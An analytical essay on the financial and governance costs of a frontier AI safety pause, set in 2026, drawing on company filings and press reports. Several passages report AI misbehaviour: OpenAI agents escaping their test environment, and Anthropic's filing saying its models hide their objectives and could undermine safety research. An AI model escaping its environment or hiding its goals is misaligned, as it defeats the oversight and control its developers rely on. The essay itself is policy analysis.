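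OpenAI is also losing far more money than Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, it had about $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $13.5 billion including stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a smaller figure that probably excludes that pay. This adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter even though revenue rose by around half, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

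| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Funds at the end of September 2026 | $131.9 billion | More than $130 billion |
| Compute commitments through 2030 | $451.6 billion | About $750 billion |
| Those commitments as a multiple of yearly revenue | 6.7 | 15 |

The last row uses OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November, about $50 billion, and four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Annualized revenue extends the current pace of sales over a full year, so OpenAI's figure is higher than the $35 billion it expects to take in during 2026.

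OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its July plan projected an outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion for 2027 to 2030, about $100 billion more than OpenAI held at the end of September, so it would need outside money even if sales grew as planned. Partners finance much of its construction, which keeps part of the cost off OpenAI's books. Borrowing directly is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

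The 2027 forecast also assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would use up $95 billion in 2027 rather than $40 billion. The money it had in September would then last until about early 2028. Serving fewer customers than planned would reduce some costs, so the money would last somewhat longer. OpenAI's annualized revenue barely changed between September and November, so slow growth is a real possibility even without a pause.

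### If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is an annual rate of $67.8 billion. If revenue stayed at that rate, Anthropic would be $2.9 billion short of its compute payments in the first year and about $49 billion short in each year after that. By the end of 2030, the shortfall would total about $163 billion.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion. Its share sales in November raised another $117.6 billion, bringing the total to about $250 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay all its compute bills through 2030 without any growth and have about $86 billion left, before other expenses.

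It also has to pay its staff and cover other costs, which were an estimated $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $22.7 billion a year. The estimate starts with total costs of $17.5 billion (revenue plus the operating loss) and subtracts $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure and the $2.0 billion donation charge.

| Period | Revenue | Compute payments | Other costs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
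| October 2026 to September 2027 | $67.8 billion | $70.7 billion | $22.7 billion | $25.6 billion |
| Each year after that, to the end of 2030 | $67.8 billion | $117.2 billion | $22.7 billion | $72.1 billion |

With these costs included, the $250 billion would run out around November 2030. Without the November share sales, the money would have run out around March 2029.

Several factors make these dates too early. Anthropic pays for much of the capacity only once suppliers deliver it, and Microsoft has already reported delays in some of the third-party chips it rents. Some of the conditional leases may never begin. Other costs include stock-based pay, which uses no cash. Anthropic will also earn interest on its reserves, and it had $14.8 billion in undrawn credit. But the calculation also leaves out taxes, any new compute Anthropic orders and the $125–150 billion estimate for TPU capacity,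 all of which would make the dates earlier.

The assumption of frozen revenue matters more than any of these, because few people propose a four-year pause. The leader's probable lead of a few weeks to three months would allow only a short one. If revenue were on course to climb from $68 billion to $140 billion a year, enough to cover the later payments and other costs, a three-month standstill could simply delay that climb by three months. Anthropic would lose three months of revenue at the higher rate and gain three at the lower one:

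0.25 × ($140 billion − $68 billion) = $18 billion

This is about 7% of Anthropic's reserves after the share sales. A permanent loss of customers would be far more serious. If rivals took enough customers to keep revenue 20% below $140 billion, Anthropic would lose $28 billion in revenue every year while its compute payments stayed the same. The purchase obligations therefore make a short pause dangerous for Anthropic mainly if it does lasting damage to sales. OpenAI is less able to absorb even a delay, because it was already counting on rapid growth and outside money to pay its bills.

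### Selling the capacity that training would have used

A training halt frees chips, and the company could use some of them to earn money. Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times its $2.4 billion cost of revenue, which is the cost of running its models for customers.

The $9.7 billion is too high for compute alone. All of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in that half-year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development budget, including salaries. Subtracting the $2.4 billion for serving paying customers from the $8.945 billion leaves about $6.5 billion, so nearly three-quarters of the compute spending went to other purposes.

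Anthropic couldn't transfer all of this, because it would still need compute to test and repair existing models, and some of the $6.5 billion may pay for free accounts or internal tools. But moving a large part of it looks technically manageable. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud providers, as Forlini describes, so it doesn't have to keep separate machines for training and for customers.

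If half the $6.5 billion could move to serving customers, Anthropic would more than double its capacity for them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar of cost of revenue. New business would probably earn less, since Anthropic might have to cut prices to attract it. At half that rate, the transferred capacity would bring in about $22 billion a year. That would cover most of the $25.6 billion shortfall in the first year of the frozen-revenue example, but less than a third of the $72.1 billion shortfall in later years.

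The estimate depends on finding buyers without offering a better model. Some clearly existed in late 2026, because Anthropic was paying extra for short-term compute to keep up with demand. Halting training then could have freed its own capacity to replace that compute. This would have saved money even without new customers, but only after the short-term contracts ended.

By 2028, Anthropic's payments of $117 billion a year would be about three times its annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that capacity is meant for future growth. If sales stopped growing, Anthropic would already have more chips than its customers could use, and halting training would add to the surplus. The argument that a halt frees useful capacity is therefore good for a short pause during a shortage but weak for a long one after demand has slowed.

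A company that paused might recover some of the cost by renting out its surplus computing capacity, if its contracts allow it. The rental market was already weakening in December 2026, when The Information reported unsold servers and falling rates for Nvidia chips. A large AI company that suddenly offered its spare capacity would push rates down further.

Anthropic could also use the chips for safety research. This would reduce revenue only later, and only if the model it didn't train would have increased sales. At the rate of early 2026, half of the $6.5 billion would give safety researchers $3.25 billion of compute every six months.

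Delaying a release does not free any training chips, and the capacity the company reserved for serving the new product may sit idle. Selling more of the old model would help, but customers waiting for the new one might not buy more of the old one.

### Chips that age and debts that grow

Computing capacity that goes unused during a pause can't be saved for later. Depreciation spreads the price of a chip over its useful life, so a $30,000 chip with a five-year life costs $500 a month whether it runs or not. A company that owns the chip has already spent the cash, but a company that leases it must keep paying. Forlini reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, on five-year leases for its own data-centre programme. Once all the leases have begun, three months' rent will be about $6.3 billion. If the company uses the chips for safety research during a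 three-month pause, it gets something for the money, but it can't recover those three months of the chips' working life.

When a company moves chips from training to serving customers, its depreciation and rent stay the same. The expense shifts from the research budget to the cost of revenue, so serving customers looks less profitable. The move improves the company's finances only by the amount customers pay for the extra capacity.

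Debt can postpone these costs, but the interest is high. The chip designer Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the amount owed instead of collecting it in cash, so $10 billion of rent grows to about $13.1 billion after three years at 9%, or $14.7 billion at 13%.

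This arrangement would help Anthropic during a short pause, because the company could keep its chips without using its cash. Over several years it would hurt Anthropic, because the debt would grow while the chips lost value. Outside lenders may face the same problem. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported debt deal of about $36 billion, not yet confirmed as closed, in which a separate company would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would cover part of the lenders' risk that the chips end up worth less than expected, but Anthropic would still owe its rent.

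Some of Anthropic's other financing could shrink if it slowed down. Google has promised up to $20 billion more through 2030, but it can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Zinner notes that Anthropic has historically exceeded the targets, so a short pause might not delay Google's money. Amazon's additional $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity. A pause would probably not affect Amazon's money if Anthropic kept its orders for that capacity, but it could if Anthropic cancelled or delayed them.

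## Investors, and who has the power to choose caution

Nearly all of the $250 billion that could fund Anthropic through a pause came from investors who bought its shares. They invested expecting growth, and a pause would delay that growth and make it less certain. Their power to resist a pause depends on who holds the votes and how soon the company needs more money.

### How a delay lowers the share price

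Buyers of shares in a fast-growing company pay mostly for profits it hasn't made yet. A simple version of their calculation is:

value today = (future yearly sales × profit margin × price per dollar of profit) ÷ (1 + r)^n

Here n is the number of years until those sales arrive, and r is the yearly return investors want. Suppose investors expect Anthropic to reach $400 billion in yearly sales in five years, with a 25% profit margin and a value of 25 times yearly profit. The company would then be worth $2.5 trillion, and an investor who wants 10% a year would pay about $1.55 trillion for it now. Anthropic listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The inputs are only illustrative, but investors must expect a great deal of growth, because they paid 22 times annualized revenue.

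| Effect of a three-month pause | Value today | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | $1,552 billion | None |
| All future sales arrive three months late | $1,516 billion | $37 billion (2.4%) |
| A fifth of future sales never arrives | $1,242 billion | $310 billion (20%) |

Investors would learn of the pause before they knew how it would turn out. If they thought there was a three-in-four chance of a simple delay and a one-in-four chance of losing a fifth of sales, the shares would fall by about 7%, or $105 billion. That is almost six times the $18 billion in revenue that Anthropic lost from a three-month standstill in the earlier example. The fall could be larger, because investors usually pay less per dollar of profit when they expect slower growth.

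A lower share price doesn't take cash out of the company. The owners bear the loss, including employees paid partly in shares. A researcher with $2 million in Anthropic shares would lose about $47,000 from a simple delay and $400,000 if a fifth of future sales disappeared. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, cite a Harvard Law Review article that calls such employees "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about a company's social mission.

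The lower price affects the company itself when it next sells shares. If investors value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, it would have to sell them about 7% of the company to raise the roughly $100 billion it needs by 2030. At half that valuation, it would have to sell about 14%. Start-ups also tend to raise money in stages, and Fried and Reiter cite research suggesting that investors can use each stage to press a company to make safety a lower priority.

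### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On 18 November it set the price at $83. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The listing was the largest on record, counting both the roughly $81 billion raised in the public offering and the $26 billion from a private sale to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia.

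Not all of this money went to the company. The seven co-founders sold 23.65 million of the 980 million shares in the public offering, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which left Anthropic with $79.4 billion. The banks that ran the sale could also buy up to 147 million more shares at the same price. That option and the private sale bring Anthropic's proceeds to the $117.6 billion counted in its reserves above.

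Anthropic had given these buyers unusual warnings in its S-1. It wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Its models increasingly do its safety research, so a model working against the company could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also said that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they behave.

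Anthropic promised investors much less about slowing down. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but would slow AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also found that its central business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop". Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if this plan failed.

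In an amendment on 2 November, the company added that it might soon reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Rijo reported that the threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" and that crossing it would trigger additional safety rules.

The warnings probably give Anthropic some legal protection, since a shareholder who loses money in a pause will find it hard to claim that the company never disclosed the risk. Anthropic said that it may delay releases, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use. But limiting Claude's use in AI research would conflict directly with the plan that the company presented as essential to its survival. Investors were therefore better prepared for a release delay than for a pause that would slow AI development.

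### OpenAI's postponed listing and difficult funding round

OpenAI struggled to raise money in the autumn of 2026, a few months after it paused parts of its frontier development. The order of events makes it hard to tell how much the pause contributed.

On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed a draft S-1. It said the listing might take a while because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. By 25 June it was considering a delay until 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). Advisers had warned that swings in technology shares could discourage small investors. OpenAI was already considering the delay before its agents escaped their test environment in July.

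OpenAI announced the delay to its stock market listing over the summer. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees not to worry if Anthropic listed first, according to Tangermann (2026) in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave a different reason, citing the work still needed on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and on cooperation between companies and governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, also reported that markets were not the cause.

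Safety may have strengthened the case for waiting, and a private company has more freedom to disappoint investors for a few months. But safety was also a more flattering explanation than weak demand for the shares, and it can't account for the discussions in June.

OpenAI then had trouble raising money. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Tangermann reported that by early November it had raised less than half of the $30 billion, at an estimated valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company then cut its target to $20 billion and was still struggling to reach it in December.

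Landymore drew on a Financial Times report in which investors complained about OpenAI's unclear accounts and how fast it was spending cash. In September the company had told them to expect $50 billion in annualized revenue, nearly $20 billion less than a month earlier. AI shares had also fallen more broadly, partly because investors feared stricter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Anthropic was also competing for the same money. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," said one investor who owned shares in both.

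These reasons are enough to explain a weak funding round even if OpenAI had never slowed down. The slowdown may still have contributed by making customers or investors doubt OpenAI's future products, and that doubt could have lowered its revenue. Anthropic raised record sums in the same market, but it also had much smaller losses, faster growth and better coding tools to sell to businesses. Only one company slowed down, and the two differed in so many other ways that nobody can measure the slowdown's effect.

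The valuation gives some idea of how bad the effect could have been. PYMNTS reported that investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion earlier in 2026. The $1.25 trillion estimate in November was 47% higher, but about 11% below what OpenAI wanted. A partial pause evidently didn't make investors abandon the company, although the few who took part in the round may have been more optimistic than those who stayed out.

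### Who may lawfully choose caution

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, US companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must also weigh the interests of other people the company affects (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

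This gives directors wide discretion. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, an informed board with no personal stake in a decision meets its duty if any person of sound judgment would have decided the same way. A board could use that standard to defend a costly pause, or just as easily to defend rapid growth. Fried and Reiter say that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must focus on value for shareholders. Even there, a board could argue that a pause protects the company's long-term value by preventing a disaster.

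Since the law leaves the choice open, it matters more who appoints the directors. Anthropic described five classes of shares in its S-1:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
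| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few matters | No |

The Trust and the founders can together choose the whole board. The Trust elects most of the directors, and the founders' 50.1% of the votes is enough to decide the other seats. Public shareholders who dislike a pause can complain or sell their shares, but they can't remove the people who ordered it.

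The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial interest in Anthropic who are supposed to protect the company's public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in areas such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic wanted them to influence decisions with consequences far beyond the company, which would seem to include pausing a frontier model.

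In practice, the Trust would have to act indirectly. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on most risk assessments and on the resulting plans for a model. If they wanted to release a model, the Trust could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but this might take too long if the release were only a week away.

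Anthropic may justify proceeding by arguing that other companies' AI already creates the same danger, so its own model adds little. Under the policy, both the board and the Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on this argument, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. This is a useful safeguard because a company under pressure from close rivals is especially likely to make that argument, but Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it.

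The Trust's independence has limits too. Before the listing, a large majority of investors could abolish it, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", though they noted that the full details were not public. Mowshowitz found in the S-1 that the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust if they act together. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that. He also thinks the trustees are better suited to general corporate oversight than to AI safety.

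An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a trust agreement could easily leave the trustees without real power, even if nobody intended it. The S-1 removes some of the secrecy that prompted this worry, but it also confirms that the people who would lose most from a fall in the share price have a way to overrule the Trust.

Shareholders who want more caution also face obstacles. Sharma reports that outside investors can enforce the trust agreement in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Few investors could afford that in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

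OpenAI's arrangement gives its nonprofit more power on paper. Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and that its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions on safety grounds. Investors have no way to end this arrangement. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so a veto would mostly be up to people who had already approved the release. Fried told Gioino that he didn't expect the current board to do anything drastic soon, and that Altman had selected it.

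Fried also predicted that if the arrangement made a listing difficult, OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general who supervise the nonprofit to loosen it. The poor funding round makes that more likely. Investors could weaken the Foundation's powers without voting on them, by refusing to buy shares until the rules change.

### The OpenAI board dispute of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board has already used its full legal power against the wishes of investors and staff. In 2023 the nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors had a duty to its mission but none to make money for investors. The six directors were Altman, company president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

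On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat or vote on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

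Employees had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and their shares could become worthless if the company fell apart.

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

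By Monday, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. They also accused the directors of saying that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. More than 700 people eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

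Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. The share sale went ahead a few months later.

The dispute was not about a pause, and no director publicly proposed to stop training or hold back a model. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, a review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to Gioino, former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. Fried and Reiter believe that concern for OpenAI's safety mission was at least part of the motive. Both accounts may be true, since directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether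 the company is being careful.

The board's decision was lawful, but it collapsed because the employees could leave together and Microsoft could hire them. Microsoft also had the chips and the rights to OpenAI's technology that a new team would need. It therefore had more influence than the directors who controlled the company, even though it was an investor with no vote.

The episode is only a partial guide to what would happen in a pause. Some employees signed out of loyalty to Altman, some because the board had explained so little, and others because they wanted to save the share sale. We can't tell from the letter how many signed for each reason. A board that announced a three-month pause and published its evidence of danger might get far more support from its staff.

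The 2023 dispute at OpenAI is strong evidence against relying on a board to impose caution on its chief executive, but much weaker evidence that a chief executive couldn't choose caution. OpenAI's board acted against a popular leader, Sam Altman, which gave employees someone to follow. If Altman or Dario Amodei ordered a pause himself, unhappy employees would have to organize without him.

Fried and Reiter compare the dispute with one at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the only earlier company they found where independent directors could override investors to protect a social mission. When Unilever bought the brand in 2000, it agreed that the brand's board could overrule it on such matters. In 2021 the directors decided to end sales in Israeli-controlled territories outside the country's 1967 borders. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. Unilever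 then arranged for the Israeli licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently, and later moved the brand into a separate company.

In both cases, the directors ended up further from their goal than they started. OpenAI's board lost the members most concerned about safety, and several of the company's most safety-minded researchers later founded possible competitors. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and an ice cream boycott has little in common with AI development. Still, the directors in each case had a clear legal right to act and underestimated how people without that right could respond.

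### Companies with a profitable parent

Google DeepMind doesn't sell shares of its own, so it has no funding round or separate valuation that a pause could hurt. Its parent, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. DeepMind employees receive Alphabet shares, whose price also depends on search, YouTube and cloud services. Employees would therefore lose a smaller percentage of their wealth from a three-month pause at DeepMind than from a similar pause at Anthropic.

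This protection isn't complete. Even Google, a very profitable company, planned to raise $80 billion from investors to expand its AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Tangermann reports that shares in Google, Amazon and Intel had fallen sharply as investors questioned the industry's debts. Some of Alphabet's value also depends on AI, because people may switch from its search engine to a rival's chatbot.

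DeepMind also has less power to decide for itself. It spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation with no trust or foundation to protect a safety mission. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes, so they could support a pause even if other shareholders objected, but no one at Alphabet has a special legal duty to consider one.

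Alphabet owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic. If Anthropic paused, Alphabet's stake would probably lose value, but DeepMind would have a chance to catch up. If DeepMind paused, some of its lost business might go to Anthropic and raise the value of Alphabet's stake. That would slightly reduce Alphabet's losses from the pause, though the stake is much too small to make up for losing its own customers.

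### After a missed revenue target

Sharma suggests testing a company's safety promises by asking what would happen if a delayed launch made it miss its revenue target. Someone must have the authority to order the delay, the company must have the money to continue, and managers who ignore the order must face consequences. He recommends that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay, including its effect on employees' pay, before they approve a launch.

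| Who might insist on caution | Who could stop them | Would their power survive a missed target? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | The Trust, through the board | Yes, if they stay united |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders and employees acting together | Yes against outside investors, probably not against founders and staff |
| The OpenAI Foundation | Staff who leave, investors who refuse new money, regulators who agree to change its powers | Legally yes, but doubtful in practice while OpenAI needs outside money |
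| Alphabet's management | Page and Brin | Yes, if the two founders agree |

Anthropic's founders are in the strongest position to choose caution. They don't need to win over new shareholders, and a three-month standstill would cost about 7% of the company's reserves. They would lose money personally if the shares fell, but the Class F share has no economic rights and would keep its 50.1% of the votes whatever the share price.

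Investors might want a pause if they feared a disaster. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, so shareholders could lose everything. In the earlier example, a simple three-month delay reduced the company's value by 2.4%, so a shareholder would gain if the delay lowered the chance of a total loss by more than about 2.4 percentage points. If the pause reduced the share price by 7%, it would have to lower that chance by more than about 7 points.

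Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. At 10%, a pause that removed a quarter of the danger would be just worthwhile in the case of a simple delay. That is a large reduction to expect from three months at one company. In Gan's model, one company had to do almost no research for 18 months to achieve it, because its rivals carried on. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that if only one or two companies have independent directors, the rest will take the business those companies give up.

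Large funds may have a better reason to accept a pause. Axios expects most institutional investors to hold shares across the AI industry. A fund that owns shares in both the leader and its rivals can recover some of its losses if customers leave the leader for a rival, but a catastrophe would damage everything it owns. Such a fund should care more about the safety of the whole industry than about which company is ahead. But employees and founders usually have most of their wealth in one company, and they have more influence over its daily decisions.

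The price investors paid for Anthropic's shares in November showed little sign of fear. The company had warned them about existential risk, and Constantin reported that a group of scientists publicly called it "not a safe AI company" the day before trading began. The shares still sold above the expected range and opened 34% higher. Some buyers may have thought that Anthropic was safer than its rivals, or that a disaster was too unlikely to matter. But they didn't demand a lower price for the risk, so the founders have little financial reason to slow down before an accident happens.

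## Researchers who leave, and in which direction

Even founders who control the votes can't make researchers stay. During a pause, some researchers would go to a rival still training new models and take their knowledge with them. Others would have more reason to stay because they already think their employer is moving too fast.

### How departures shorten a lead

A training halt would be hardest on the researchers who make models more capable. They would lose the chips they use to test ideas, have fewer new results to publish, and expect smaller gains on their shares. A rival or a well-funded new company could offer them chips, a project and new shares.

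These recruits speed up the rival simply by adding to its staff. They also know which methods worked at their old company and which failed, so the rival can skip some experiments. If this knowledge saves the rival k months, the earlier formula for the length of a slow period becomes:

T = (L − k) ÷ (r − s)

Suppose a leader that is three months ahead stops completely. If recruits make the rival 10% faster, the pause can last 2.7 months rather than three before the rival catches up. If they instead bring a month's worth of knowledge, it can last two months. If they do both, it can last 1.8 months.

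These inputs are illustrative, because the only evidence is individual cases and nobody has published measurements of how much time a recruit saves an AI company. The saving could be close to zero when companies are a few weeks apart and have probably found most of the same methods. It is probably larger when the leader has a technique that nobody else knows about.

Companies have already taken chips away from researchers and restricted what they publish for commercial reasons. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT, and that senior staff left as a result. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and was holding some back for six months. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*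 (Nolan, 2026) reported that DeepMind's hiring advantage shrank over the same period. But DeepMind was also turning from open-ended science to products, and its rivals were offering shares that would soon be worth a lot, so the effect of the publication rules alone is unknown. A safety pause might bother researchers less than a permanent change of direction, especially if they agreed with the reason for the pause.

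### What holds researchers in place

Employees usually earn their shares gradually, a process called vesting, and lose any unvested shares if they leave. At Anthropic, nothing vests in the first six months, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Suppose a researcher has $4 million in unvested shares. In the earlier example, a simple three-month delay would reduce the shares' value by about $95,000, but quitting would cost the researcher the full $4 million. A modest fall in the share price is therefore a poor reason to leave, unless a rival offers to replace the lost shares.

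Unvested shares also do less to keep researchers than they once did. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google has given top researchers stock that vests faster than usual to stop rivals from luring them away. Faster vesting makes staying more attractive at first but leaves researchers with less to lose if they quit later. Anthropic's stock market listing also gives employees a way to sell shares they have already earned, as *Anthropic files for IPO* (Tom's Hardware) noted, so those who were waiting to cash out will have less reason to stay.

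The law does little to stop researchers from leaving. A non-compete clause forbids an employee to join a competitor for a set time after leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict non-compete clauses to keep elite researchers. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, treats these clauses as void, even when the employee signed one in another state. British courts can enforce reasonable ones, so Google DeepMind has more protection against losing its London staff to competitors.

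Researchers everywhere still have a duty to keep trade secrets. They can't take code or documents, but they can use their general skill and experience, which is hard to separate from trade secrets. A researcher who remembers that an expensive experiment failed can steer a new employer away from it without copying anything.

Employees' loyalty is harder to measure. When Meta made very large offers to Anthropic employees in 2025, Amodei refused to match them because he thought this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. According to the news digest OODA Loop, he said that employees were staying anyway. But they also owned shares in a fast-growing company, so their decision to stay doesn't show whether they would have stayed through a pause. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Amodei was warning staff that more and more people were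 joining for money rather than the mission.

### Noam Shazeer and Google's unreleased chatbot

The clearest early case of researchers leaving because their company held back was at Google. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer there, began building a chatbot as a side project. Noam Shazeer later joined him. Shazeer had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The team's chatbot, eventually named LaMDA, was probably ahead of anything the public could use.

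De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers try the chatbot LaMDA, to build it into the company's voice assistant and later to offer a public demonstration. Executives turned them down several times, and at least once said the chatbot didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked the two to stay but wouldn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

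Safety was only part of Google's reasoning. Executives also worried about the company's reputation and the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue. This resembles Arrow's replacement effect, in which a company with a profitable product gains less from a new one.

Character later began to struggle. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back, Kruppa and Thomas (2024) reported in *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius*. The payment was officially for a licence to Character's technology, but people inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for it, according to OODA Loop. Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who helped arrange the deal, said the company had been too timid about releasing AI products, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To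 Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models, but left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. A few days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper several times, thought he was more likely drawn by the scientific opportunity at Anthropic than by money, though neither Jumper nor Shazeer had publicly given a reason.

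The events of 2021 show that delaying a release can drive away the people who built the product, but they are much weaker evidence that departures shorten a lead. Google lost its public lead in chatbots to OpenAI's ChatGPT a year after the two men left, but neither had gone to OpenAI. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the Transformer, which Google researchers had described in a published paper. Publishing that research and delaying its own release probably hurt Google's lead more than the two resignations did.

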